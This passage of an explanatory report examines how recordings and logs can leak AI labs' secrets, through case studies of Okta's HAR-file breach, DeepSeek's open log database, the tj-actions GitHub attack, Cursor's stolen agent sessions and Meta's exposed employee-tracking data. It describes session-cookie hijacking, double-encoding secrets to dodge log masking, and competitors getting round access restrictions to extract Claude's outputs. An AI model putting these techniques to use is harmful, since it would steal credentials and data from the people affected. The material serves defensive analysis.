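Anthropic is the alleged victim and supports export controls on China, so it has an interest in the story. But it isn't the only company to report such activity. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, three leading US developers disclosed large-scale extraction in February 2026. One of them, OpenAI, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

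The attackers in these campaigns had live access and could choose their questions, whereas someone who steals recordings gets only the answers to whatever the researchers asked. But those recordings may include material that no customer can buy. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, which suggests that it couldn't get them in full through ordinary access. A researcher's notebook might contain the complete traces, or outputs from a model months before its release. Competitors clearly want outputs from the newest model they can reach. During its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

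### Algorithmic insights

Reasoning traces help a competitor copy what one model can do. Algorithmic insights can help it build better models of its own, and they take up the least space of anything discussed here. Consider a made-up ablation table, which shows what happens when researchers change one part of a training method at a time:

| Run | Change | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.41 |
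| 2 | New data filter | 2.33 |
| 3 | New learning schedule | 2.40 |
| 4 | Both | 2.32 |

Loss measures a model's errors, so lower is better. The table is only about 150 characters long, but a competitor can learn from it that the filter is worth building and that the schedule hardly matters, without doing four training runs. If the next cell prints the filter's settings, the competitor can start building it immediately.

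Other records of this kind are also only a few kilobytes, including a full configuration and a loss curve (the model's error over the course of training) stored as a few hundred numbers. Interpreting these records doesn't take the kind of mathematics that token scores require. A later section describes how a supplier exposed some labs' training methods.

As a measure of what such knowledge is worth in total, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Most single insights contribute only a fraction of that gain, and many lose their value quickly because other labs find the same idea or a better one.

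The report, which draws on 20 experts, found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Before publication, the idea could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or to someone who can sell it to them. Anyone with enough hardware can use stolen weights immediately, but the weights are tied to one model. A good method can improve every model a competitor trains afterwards.

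### Which artifacts matter most

For a competitor that can train its own models, a rough ranking looks like this, starting with the most valuable:

| Artifact | Approximate size | How much a default printout shows | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 140 GB | Almost nothing | Run the model |
| Configuration and ablation table | A few KB | Everything | Improve their own models |
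| 1,000 reasoning traces | 20 MB | Everything | Train an imitation |
| Complete rank-8 adapter | 200 MB | Almost nothing | Copy a fine-tuned model, if they have the original |
| 8,200 full score lists | 1.6 GB | Six scores per list | Find the hidden size and an approximate last layer |
| One activation | 74 KB as text | Six numbers | Learn a little about one input |
| Default printout of all 560 matrices | 180 KB | Everything | Very little |

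The order of the first two rows could depend on who obtains the record. A competitor with a better model may have no use for the checkpoint but could still learn from the ablation table. For a criminal group that can't train models, the table may be worth only what a buyer would pay.

The ranking also shows why a lab can't judge a recording by its size. An alarm for large transfers might catch someone copying a checkpoint, but it would miss the ablation table. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights could rely more on keeping them in one place. At the second of its five security levels, weights stay on servers and off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a lab could isolate its insights so completely, because researchers need them in their code, notes and conversations. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the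 2024 report, counts 38 ways to attack weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add six more kinds of attack, including looking over someone's shoulder. In a 2016 experiment they cite, testers at 46 companies obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking around. Those were ordinary workplaces, not AI labs, but someone watching a session recording has a better view than any of the testers had and can pause it.

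At the third of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend both monitoring staff for signs of insider theft and limiting screen capture and clipboard copying. These measures can conflict, because a lab that stops its researchers from taking screenshots but records their screens still creates the copy it wanted to prevent.

The main recommendation is to divide research into compartments, so that nobody can see all of a lab's methods. At the fourth level, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and an attacker who takes over every server in one compartment learns nothing about the others. A lab that records every team needs to divide its recordings the same way, instead of keeping them all in one log store under one key.

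## How recorded browser sessions let attackers into Okta's customers in 2023

A recording can also give away a login that nobody typed or printed. In autumn 2023, an attacker stole recordings of browser sessions from Okta, the login software company, and used them to get into Okta customers' systems. The customers had made the recordings to get technical support, not to monitor staff, and none is known to be an AI lab. But three of them published accounts of the attack, so we can follow each step from a recording to a working login.

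### What a HAR file contains

When a website fails for one customer, support staff often can't reproduce the fault. They ask the customer for a HAR file (short for HTTP Archive), which is a recording of a browser's traffic. The customer opens the browser's developer tools, repeats the steps that fail and saves the result. The file lists the requests the browser sent and the responses it got back, in the same JSON format as a notebook. Here is a simplified, made-up entry:

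```json
{
  "request": {
    "method": "GET",
    "headers": [
      {"name": "Accept-Language", "value": "en-GB"},
      {"name": "Cookie", "value": "session=EXAMPLE-b7e4d1"}
    ]
  },
  "response": {"status": 403}
}
```

The support engineer needs the last part, where the code 403 means that the server refused the request. A thief needs the cookie.

A website normally checks a user's password and second factor (such as a hardware key) once, at login. It then gives the browser a session token, usually in a cookie, which the browser sends with every later request in place of the password. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, calls a typical session cookie a bearer token, meaning anyone who has it can act as the user. Someone who steals the cookie doesn't have to log in, so a longer password or a better second factor doesn't stop them.

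### How the attacker reached the files

The attacker entered Okta's support system through a service account, an account meant for programs rather than people. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Bradbury (2023), then Okta's chief security officer, reports that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and that the service account's username and password were saved in that Google account. Bradbury thought the attacker had most likely obtained them by breaking into the employee's Google account or personal device.

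The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023) points out that service accounts can't use a second factor the way people do. It quotes the journalist Dan Goodin, who argued that Okta should have allowed logins to the account only from certain network addresses.

The attacker had access from September 28 to October 17 and opened files belonging to 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the attacker used to take over sessions at five customers. *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), Okta's first public notice, stressed that the support system was separate from the customer login service, which the breach had not affected. That separation didn't protect the five customers, because the tokens in their files were enough to take over their sessions.

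### Who noticed, and when

The three customers that published accounts were 1Password, which makes a password manager; BeyondTrust, which sells access security software; and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. All three detected the attacker before Okta told them about the breach.

| Customer | Detected the attacker | Got confirmation of Okta's breach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | September 29 | October 20 | 21 days |
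| BeyondTrust | October 2 | October 19 | 17 days |
| Cloudflare | October 18 | October 19 | More than 24 hours |

According to 1Password's internal *Security Incident report* (2023), an IT employee had made a HAR file at Okta's request and uploaded it over hotel Wi-Fi at the end of a company event. The attacker used the recorded session to activate a connection that could let people log in to 1Password's Okta system through Google, then requested a list of administrators. 1Password found out by luck, because that request triggered an email to the employee, who hadn't asked for the list. 1Password had already removed the Google connection when the attacker came back on October 2 to use it.

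1Password's IT staff then made a new HAR file, and its security team reproduced the attack by loading the file's cookies into a browser. This proved that a HAR file was enough to take over a session, but the team still didn't know how the attacker had got the original. Okta's logs showed that its support engineer had opened that file only after the attack. To test the logs, 1Password downloaded the file from the support case and confirmed that they recorded the download. The team therefore ruled out the support engineer. Its leading theory became malware on the employee's laptop, although a scan had found none.

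The test did not cover a second way to reach the file. Bradbury later explained that opening a file from a support case created one type of log entry, while opening it from the system's Files tab created another with a different record number. The attacker had used the Files tab, so Okta's investigators, who searched the entries linked to support cases, overlooked the downloads for 14 days.

BeyondTrust had more reason to suspect Okta, because an attacker used one of its administrators' session cookies within 30 minutes of the administrator uploading a HAR file on October 2. The attacker connected from an address in Malaysia. The administrator had logged in with a FIDO2 security key, a strong second factor, but this didn't stop the attacker from using the cookie. BeyondTrust (2023) reports that a rule allowing only company-managed devices kept the attacker out of the administration website.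 The attacker then sent commands through Okta's API, the interface for programs, which accepted the same cookie without applying that rule. They created an account called `svc_network_backup`, a name chosen to resemble BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring detected the new account, and staff disabled it before the attacker could use it.

BeyondTrust's staff rarely made HAR files, so the one from that day stood out. After ruling out its own systems as the source, the company told Okta on October 3 that somebody had probably broken into Okta's support department. Okta's deputy chief information security officer told KrebsOnSecurity that Okta initially believed the alert did not come from a breach of its own systems. BeyondTrust repeated the warning on October 11 and 13, and on the 13th it also gave Okta the attacker's network address. Okta searched for that address instead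 of looking through individual cases. That search led it to the service account on October 16, and it disabled the account the next day.

Cloudflare detected its attack on October 18, 2023. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report that the attacker took a token from a support ticket and compromised two employee accounts. They conclude that the attacker still had access to Okta's support system that day, although Okta says it cut off access on October 17.

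The two companies' evidence is consistent if the attacker downloaded Cloudflare's file before losing access to Okta's support system. On October 18, Okta discovered that its logs were missing the last hours of the intrusion. On October 19, it found more stolen files in the completed logs and revoked the tokens inside them. If Cloudflare's file was one of these, its token still worked after the attacker had lost access to the support system.

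### How long a stolen session lasts

A thief can use a session token from a HAR file only until it expires or someone revokes it. If an administrator uploads the file one hour into a 12-hour session, the thief has up to 11 hours to use the token.

Many sessions last much longer than that. Balliauw (2026) notes in *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* that a copied cookie may work for weeks. Some websites also extend a session each time someone uses it, so a thief can keep it alive.

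A month later, the attacker returned to Cloudflare with one access token and three service account credentials that had been stolen in the Okta breach and still worked, according to Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. Cloudflare had not replaced them because it mistakenly believed they were unused, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloudflare Suffers Breach After Failing to Rotate Stolen Okta Credentials*. The attacker explored Cloudflare's network from November 14, reached its internal wiki and bug database, and saw a limited amount of source code before Cloudflare shut off all access on November 24.

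### Cleaning the file and limiting the session

Okta already advised customers to remove cookies and tokens from HAR files before sharing them, but it accepted files that still contained them. Asking customers to clean a large technical file is a weak safeguard, especially when they are busy fixing something else. authentik (2023), a competitor of Okta, points out that even cleaning tools can't guarantee a safe file. For example, a tool that deletes every `Cookie` line could miss a copy of the token in a web address or response text. If the fault involves the login itself, the support engineer may need some of the information the tool removes.

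Logging out before uploading the file is a simpler precaution. It works if the website cancels the session on its server, but not if it only deletes the cookie from the user's browser.

1Password shortened its administrators' sessions after the attack, and BeyondTrust recommends that other Okta customers do the same. Shorter sessions give a thief less time but require more frequent logins. They wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack on BeyondTrust, because the attacker needed no more than half an hour.

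Okta's main change was to tie administrators' sessions to their network. If an administrator's connection appears to move to a different network, Okta makes them log in again. This would probably have stopped someone in Malaysia from using a BeyondTrust administrator's cookie. It is less useful against an attacker who can send traffic through the victim's network, and it can interrupt travelling administrators. Customers initially had to switch the feature on.

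In its closing statement on the incident, Okta describes another check, which asks administrators for a second factor before high-impact actions. A thief with only a cookie would fail it. But as BeyondTrust found, a rule on the administration website is of limited use if the API accepts the same cookie without enforcing that rule.

### Tying a session to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a newer technology that Google developed with input from Microsoft. When a user logs in, the browser creates a key pair. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays in a security chip that won't export it. The website then issues cookies that expire quickly, and the browser has to prove it has the private key to get a new one.

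A HAR file from such a session could still contain a cookie, but not the private key. If cookies lasted ten minutes, a thief who opened the file half an hour later would find only expired ones and couldn't renew them. A faster thief could use the current cookie until it expired, as Delitz (2025) notes in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*. DBSC also doesn't stop malware that acts from the victim's computer. Chrome's developers say in *Intent to Ship* (2026) that they want to force attackers to act from there because they are easier to detect.

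*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports that Google has seen a "significant reduction in session theft" on its own protected sessions, but gives no figure.

DBSC spread quickly in 2026, mostly within Google's own products. Chrome introduced it on Windows early in the year and then began a gradual release on macOS. In May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that DBSC was on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Other websites have to add it themselves. Report URI, a website monitoring service, has offered it at every login since September 1, and Helme found that it protected 67.7% of active sessions three weeks later. Most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so the share may differ elsewhere.

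When a browser doesn't support DBSC, the website falls back to an ordinary cookie that a thief can copy. In February, neither Firefox's nor Safari's developers had taken a public position on DBSC. The chief technology officer of Vercel, a web hosting platform, said in November that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported it, though Delitz reports that Microsoft also lists it for Edge. Zorz (2026) reports in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* that Vercel is introducing DBSC slowly because connected apps needed special handling.

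DBSC doesn't yet fully cover single sign-on, the service Okta sells, which lets people use one login for many websites. Ackerman and colleagues say Google is still working on tying the sessions at all those websites to the same device key. Okta took part in the DBSC trials and has its own device-bound sign-on in early access for Mac and Windows computers enrolled with Okta, according to its release notes.

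AI researchers also do much of their work in terminals, and a browser feature can't protect the tokens that command-line tools use. Vercel is developing a related protection called DPoP for its command-line tool.

### From support files to research recordings

Okta's customers made their HAR files for troubleshooting and did not mean to share a login. An AI lab that records a researcher's session for security might similarly store a working credential without anyone noticing. If the recording system is easier to break into than the research servers, an attacker has a reason to start there. The lab also needs to log every way of opening a recording, including search results, exports and direct storage access, because an investigator who checks only the playback page could repeat Okta's mistake.

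Screen video is less risky than a HAR file because it captures only what the screen displays, not the raw traffic, which includes tokens that the user never sees. A video of the made-up session above would show the error message but not the cookie, unless the administrator had the developer tools open. Terminal recordings fall in between. For example, Jupyter by default prints a web address containing a login token when it starts, so a recording of the terminal would include the token. A thief could use it only if the server was still running and they could reach it over the network.

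Continuous recording would also make a theft harder to trace. BeyondTrust could connect the attack to one unusual file that an administrator had uploaded half an hour earlier. At a lab that records every session, nearly every token theft would come soon after a recording, so investigators couldn't tell from the timing alone whether the thief took the token from a recording or from the researcher's computer.

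## How DeepSeek and GitHub users leaked secrets through logs

Okta's customers chose to make and send each recording, but most logs build up automatically as programs run, and other software gathers them in one place. In January 2025, researchers found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database of logs open to the internet. Two months later, an attacker made automated jobs on GitHub print their credentials into logs, many of which were public. Neither case involved recordings of researchers, but AI labs collect the printed output of their training jobs in much the same way.

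### DeepSeek's open database

Soon after DeepSeek became famous for its reasoning model, R1, Wiz checked how well the company protected its systems from outsiders. Wiz's researchers found about 30 DeepSeek addresses that anyone could reach over the internet. Most looked harmless, including the chatbot, a status page and some documentation. The researchers then tried less common ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but two DeepSeek addresses also accepted connections on 8123 and 9000.

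Those ports led to a ClickHouse database that required no password. ClickHouse is open-source software for searching large amounts of data quickly, and companies often use it to store logs. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers found the database within minutes of starting.

ClickHouse has a web page on which users can type queries. Wiz used it to list the tables in the database and noticed one called `log_stream`, which contained more than 1 million entries. These were its most revealing columns:

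| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Times of the entries, starting on January 6, 2025 |
| `span_name` | References to DeepSeek's internal programming interfaces |
| `string.values` | Plain-text logs, including chats, API keys and details of the servers |
| `_service` | The DeepSeek service that produced the entry |
| `_source` | The origin of the request, with more chats and API keys, and the layout of folders |

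Wiz published its findings on January 29, so the entries covered about three weeks. A million entries in that time is about 45,000 a day. DeepSeek's chatbot had millions of users by then, so the table probably held only a small part of their conversations.

Wiz reports that the database gave anyone full control over its operations, which would normally include changing and deleting entries. A thief could therefore have deleted evidence from the logs that investigators would need. Depending on DeepSeek's settings, a visitor might also have been able to read other files on the server, including passwords. Wiz's researchers didn't test how far an attacker could have gone because, for ethical reasons, they only listed what the database contained.

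Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz doesn't say how long it had been open or whether anyone else had read it. The oldest entries date from January 6, but the database could have become reachable before or after that. Since Wiz found it with ordinary scanning techniques, other people could have found it too. To be safe, DeepSeek would also have had to find every API key in the million entries and get each one revoked.

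### Why log stores end up open

When a service breaks, the engineer on duty may have to search the logs of dozens of programs, including some that other teams wrote, to find the fault quickly. Companies therefore put the logs in one fast database and let many people search it. Passwords and access rules slow these searches, so a web page that accepts any query is convenient for engineers, but it also lets a thief search the logs.

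Logs also enter the database without anyone checking what they contain. Suppose a lab starts a training run on 500 machines, and the launch script prints the run's settings on each one, including a token for the lab's storage. If the run crashes and restarts 20 times, the database will contain 10,500 copies of the token, even though no engineer decided to save it there.

Companies also tend to think of log stores as tools for keeping servers running. A log store can hold the same data as a customer database, but the database usually gets a security review because everyone knows it holds customer data. One of the two DeepSeek addresses began with `dev`, a common label for development systems, which suggests that the company didn't consider it a place for sensitive data.

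The same kind of mistake still happens. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) describes open cloud storage belonging to 302.ai, a service that offers access to many AI models. The news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files there, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody has confirmed that an attacker copied them.

An AI lab's searchable log store can reveal information that no single file contains. A training job typically prints its settings at the start and its loss as it runs. If the store holds logs from a few hundred runs, one query can list each run's settings and final loss. That list is an ablation table like the one in the section on model checkpoints, even if nobody at the lab wrote one.

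### An attack that printed credentials

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as testing a program each time a developer changes it. GitHub gives each job the credentials it needs, for example a key for publishing the program. Whatever the job prints goes into a log, which is public if the project is public.

Developers build these jobs partly from ready-made components, called actions, that other people maintain. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Gil, Hahami and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

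In March 2025, an attacker used a stolen token to add malicious code to the action, then pointed all its version labels to that code. Any project using a version label would run the attacker's code the next time its job started, even if nobody at the project had changed anything. Projects that identified the action by the fingerprint of its exact code were safe, but only about 30% of the references GitGuardian examined used a fingerprint.

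The malicious code searched the memory of the machine running the job for values that GitHub's software had labelled as secret, and printed them in the log. The attacker found the credentials using the same labels that help GitHub protect them. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub tokens, tokens for the software library npm and private encryption keys among the secrets the attack could disclose.

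The attacker had stolen the token in a similar way. Gil and colleagues traced the attack back to another project, SpotBugs, in November 2024. From there the attacker moved to a group of projects called reviewdog, planted code in one of its actions and used it to steal a token from tj-actions. The attacker first targeted a public project of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, but couldn't use the credentials they got there. They then launched the wider attack, which the security company StepSecurity detected on March 14.

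A record of the attacker moving the version labels in the reviewdog project would have helped investigators, but GitHub's audit log left out such changes for organisations on its free plan.

### How many projects leaked

Most of the 23,000 repositories leaked nothing, because a job had to run during the attack for secrets to be printed in its log. GitGuardian and the security company Endor Labs each counted the leaks from public logs. Endor Labs' figures appear in Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*.

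| | GitGuardian | Endor Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the action | About 14,000 repositories | 5,416 repositories |
| Ran a job during the attack | 1,104 runs | 614 repositories |
| Affected | 276 runs with signs of the attack | 218 repositories that leaked secrets |

The two companies counted different things, but both found that a few hundred projects or runs were affected. The true number could be higher, because GitGuardian couldn't inspect another 256 runs whose owners had already followed security experts' advice and deleted the logs.

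GitGuardian found 603 leaked secrets. Of these, 466 were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job and that expire when the job ends or within 24 hours. The other 137 included AWS keys and personal GitHub tokens, which can last much longer. By the time GitGuardian tested the secrets, only 1% still worked. GitGuardian credits the owners' quick response, but the short life of most of the tokens must have helped too.

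### Why it mattered who could read the logs

The attacker only had to make the jobs print their secrets and then read the public logs, which anyone else could also read, including criminals who had no part in the attack. Credential thieves usually send what they find to a server they control, but StepSecurity found no evidence that this code sent secrets anywhere, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*.

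GitGuardian argues that the attacker who printed secrets to the logs probably couldn't collect them fast enough to use the temporary tokens, and suggests that the attacker may have been after one particular project. StepSecurity describes a later campaign, GhostAction, that avoided this delay. Its malicious jobs sent 3,325 secrets directly to an attacker's server, so restricting who can read the logs wouldn't have stopped the theft.

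Private logs were safer, but they could still leak credentials. Legit Security, which sells software security tools, warned that contractors and outside collaborators can often read a private project's build logs even if they have no right to see its credentials. AI labs are closer to this case because their job logs are normally private. A researcher with no access to another team's storage may still be able to search that team's job output and find the storage token.

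### How masking misses a secret

GitHub tries to keep credentials out of logs by replacing them with asterisks. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that the machine running the job does this itself. The machine already has the credentials the job uses, so it can search the output for those exact values, whereas the scanners described earlier have to search for text that looks like a credential.

The weakness is that a program can print the same secret in many forms. Take a made-up password, `EXAMPLE/93fk`, and a simple masking program that looks only for that text:

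| How the job prints the password | Text the program sees | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | `EXAMPLE/93fk` | Yes |
| As part of a web address | `EXAMPLE%2F93fk` | No |
| Across two lines | `EXAMPLE/` and then `93fk` | No |

Anyone who reads the log can easily work out the password from either of the last two forms. GitHub therefore also looks for common encodings, such as Base64, which rewrites data using a small set of ordinary characters. But it can't anticipate every way of rewriting a value, and it tells users that masking is not guaranteed. The malicious version of changed-files encoded the secrets twice, so the logs contained neither the original values nor their usual encoded forms. According to Legit Security, the purpose was to avoid automatic detection.

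Secrets can also leak without an attacker. If a team stores a username and password together as one secret, the masking program looks for the whole text. It won't find a match if a job extracts the password and prints it alone. GitHub advises users not to store structured data as a secret for this reason. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a rule that flags jobs in which a secret passes through a common conversion function.

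The machine running a job can mask only the secrets that job uses. If one job saves a credential to a file and a second job prints the file, the second job's machine may not mask it. It may also miss a credential that a program creates while it runs, such as a new session token. Developers can add values to the masking list during a job. GitHub also masks some credentials by their format, including database connection strings and its own tokens, but neither method covers everything a research program might print.

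Masking still helps because it removes many credentials before they reach the log store, but it does little to protect a lab's algorithmic insights. A lab can put a storage token on the masking list before a job starts, but not a loss that nobody has measured yet. The lab could hide all losses and training settings, but then researchers couldn't use the logs to follow the run.

When a secret gets into a log, GitHub tells users to delete the log and replace the secret. If a lab has already forwarded the log to a central store, only replacing the secret helps.

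### Stolen agent sessions at Cursor

DeepSeek's database had no access protection. In 2026, attackers got into a better protected store of session records at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and used credentials from those records to break into other systems.

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, Cursor kept records of coding agents' sessions in cloud storage and shared them with Fireworks, a company that runs and trains AI models for others. The records came from users who hadn't switched on Cursor's privacy mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on them. Fireworks exposed its access key to the storage, and an attacker used the key to copy the records. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks suffered two intrusions in October.

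The key gave read-only access, so the attacker couldn't change or delete anything. That protected the records as evidence but didn't protect their contents, since the attacker only needed to read them.

A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor hadn't removed. The attacker used these to get into Cursor staff's accounts on online services and found archived source code, customer support emails and summaries of other agent conversations. They also found credentials that customers had sent to Cursor's support team, much as Okta's customers had sent HAR files. On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's online store for add-ons. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

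Cursor says that the leak exposed the records of fewer than 0.05% of users without privacy mode, and the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of customers. But the attacker needed only a few working credentials to reach much more than the records themselves. Most of the records dated from 2025, so at least some of the credentials had probably kept working for ten months or more. By contrast, most of the tokens in the GitHub attack had expired within a day.

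Other Fireworks customers had to work out what their stored text contained. According to *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), by the digital workspace company Notion, Fireworks reported a theft on November 2 of data that proved to be artificial test material. On November 6 it warned that the thieves might also have taken customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed the full set of stolen data, which included transcripts of Notion customers' AI chats. Notion had kept the transcripts for a feature that analyses how customers use AI, and it told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

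Direct evidence shows that thieves look for credentials in text of this kind. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a test that sent AI providers nearly 2 million bait prompts and identified three providers that had been breached. Somebody tried stolen AWS keys within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a product to keep credentials out of prompts, but a separate disclosure by the AI cloud company Together AI supports the same conclusion. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder downloaded samples of customers' prompts that the company had kept for software testing. Security researchers had planted five of the credentials in those samples as decoys. The intruder got in because one of Together AI's coding agents had published a credential on GitHub.

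After its breach, Cursor replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen. Where it could, it also restricted the network locations from which its service providers accept its credentials. It now scans all its code repositories for credentials and is extending the scans to other internal data.

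## How Meta's recordings of its own staff became readable company-wide

In June 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found that data recorded from its US employees' computers was open to everyone at the company. Reading it took only an ordinary staff account, whereas Cursor's attacker needed a stolen key to read other people's sessions. Meta had collected the data to train AI models, not to catch misuse, but its software captured much of what a security recorder would.

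### What the software captured

Meta told staff about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in April 2026. The company wanted to build AI agents that could do office work, but its models still struggled with simple tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. A Meta spokesperson said the company would use the data only to train models and that safeguards would protect "sensitive content", but didn't explain what the software would leave out.

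The list of apps and websites had more than 200 entries, Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported in May. It included Gmail, Google Chat, a code editor and Meta's internal AI assistant, according to Neowin's *Backlash forces Meta to scale back employee keystroke tracking plans*. The software sent so much data that some employees working from home used up a month's internet allowance within days. It also captured emails and messages that colleagues in other countries sent to US staff, even though Meta hadn't installed it on the senders' computers.

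A keystroke log can reveal passwords that a video of the same session would not show. A login page normally displays a typed password as dots, but the log contains the actual characters unless the software skips password fields.

MCI may have collected copied text as well. One employee analysed its log files with Anthropic's Claude and concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software. According to the employee's analysis, this gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses and anything employees copied and pasted, which it stored unencrypted. Other employees repeated the analysis, according to Paul and Sterling, but Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" and declined to discuss the details. If the employee was right, MCI could have captured a token that someone copied from a password manager, even if it never appeared on the screen.

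### What employees feared

Employees asked in April how Meta would avoid capturing their health and financial information. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that Gmail was an approved app, so people with concerns might prefer not to check personal email at work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* also quotes Bosworth telling staff that the project had passed a privacy review and that they couldn't opt out on their work laptops.

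In May, more than 1,600 employees signed a petition that warned of "potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the number later passed 1,800, and that employees feared the software would capture data such as passwords, immigration documents and credit card details.

Meta made some concessions on June 2. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its AI division, told staff that they could request exemptions and pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Kasriel also wrote that the team remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch".

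A pause button helps only if the employee knows something sensitive is about to appear. Someone can pause the software before opening a tax form, but not before a colleague unexpectedly sends them a password, and the colleague can't pause the recipient's software.

### Four days in June

Meta discovered the exposure on Thursday, June 18, sixteen days after Kasriel's memo. According to Kasriel, the company dealt with it within four hours, but the first fix didn't hold and Meta had to restrict access further (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*).

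On Monday, June 22, a Meta engineer issued an internal security notice describing exposed "employee data across 45,000 hive tables", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) reports that Meta classed the incident as a SEV 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5. Meta suspended MCI the same day.

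Most of the details come from internal documents that journalists saw, and Meta has confirmed only some of them in public:

| Detail | Evidence | Meta's public position |
|---|---|---|
| All staff could read the data | Security notice and three employees who spoke to WIRED | Confirmed an incident; Bosworth later said the data was in the wrong place internally |
| The data filled 45,000 tables | Security notice | No confirmation |
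| It included private conversations, full AI prompts and performance data | Internal documents | No confirmation |
| It included passwords, tax records or medical records | Employees' fears | No confirmation |
| Nobody misused it | Meta's statement | "No indication at this time" of improper access |

Meta's executives were more open with their own staff. In an internal post that WIRED saw, Bosworth admitted that MCI had not met the standards in its privacy review. Two months earlier, he had assured employees that the programme was "tightly controlled" and had the same access controls as other sensitive data.

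Business Standard reported in September that MCI was still suspended two months after the halt. Meta said it hadn't permanently cancelled the programme and that participation would be optional if the programme returned. The company hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data.

### How a copy can lose its permissions

Hive is open-source software for running a data warehouse, a large store where a company gathers data from many sources so that staff can analyse it together. Facebook engineers originally built it. A Hive table looks to users like a spreadsheet with named columns, but its contents are ordinary files in shared storage. Hive keeps a catalogue of which files belong to which table.

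A table can have ten rows or ten billion, so the count of 45,000 tables doesn't show how much data was open or how many people it concerned. Scripts can create tables automatically, and one that made a table a day for each of 200 apps would have created 11,600 between April 21, when MCI was first reported, and June 18.

Suppose that only ten people can open a table of recorded keystrokes. One of them is a researcher who wants some typing samples for an experiment and runs this command, in which all the names are made up:

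```sql
CREATE TABLE shared_research.typing_samples AS
SELECT app, typed_text
FROM mci_restricted.keystrokes;
```

The last two lines read two columns from the restricted table, and the first line saves the result as a new table in an area called `shared_research`. Hive checks that the researcher may read the original, but it doesn't normally copy the original's access list to the new table. Depending on how the company has set up Hive, access to the new table follows either the permissions that its creator and administrators give it or those of the folder that holds its files. If all staff can read everything in `shared_research`, they can now read the typing samples. The original table still has the same ten readers, so a check of its permissions would find nothing wrong.

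A derived table like this can reveal more than its source. A raw keystroke log might have one row for each key, so a search for a name or password would find nothing until a researcher had joined the keys into sentences.

Bosworth's explanations fit this pattern. The internal post from June 22 blamed "misconfigured ACLs", or access control lists, which specify who can open what. In an interview released in July, Bosworth said that the MCI data itself was "quite secure" and that few people had access to it, but that a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put a transformed version of it somewhere it wasn't supposed to go (The Next Web, *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'*). *Meta Stops Employee Tracking Program Over Security Concerns* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that Kasriel also told staff the exposure involved data derived from MCI. Meta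 hasn't published a technical account, so the command above shows a likely kind of mistake, not the actual one.

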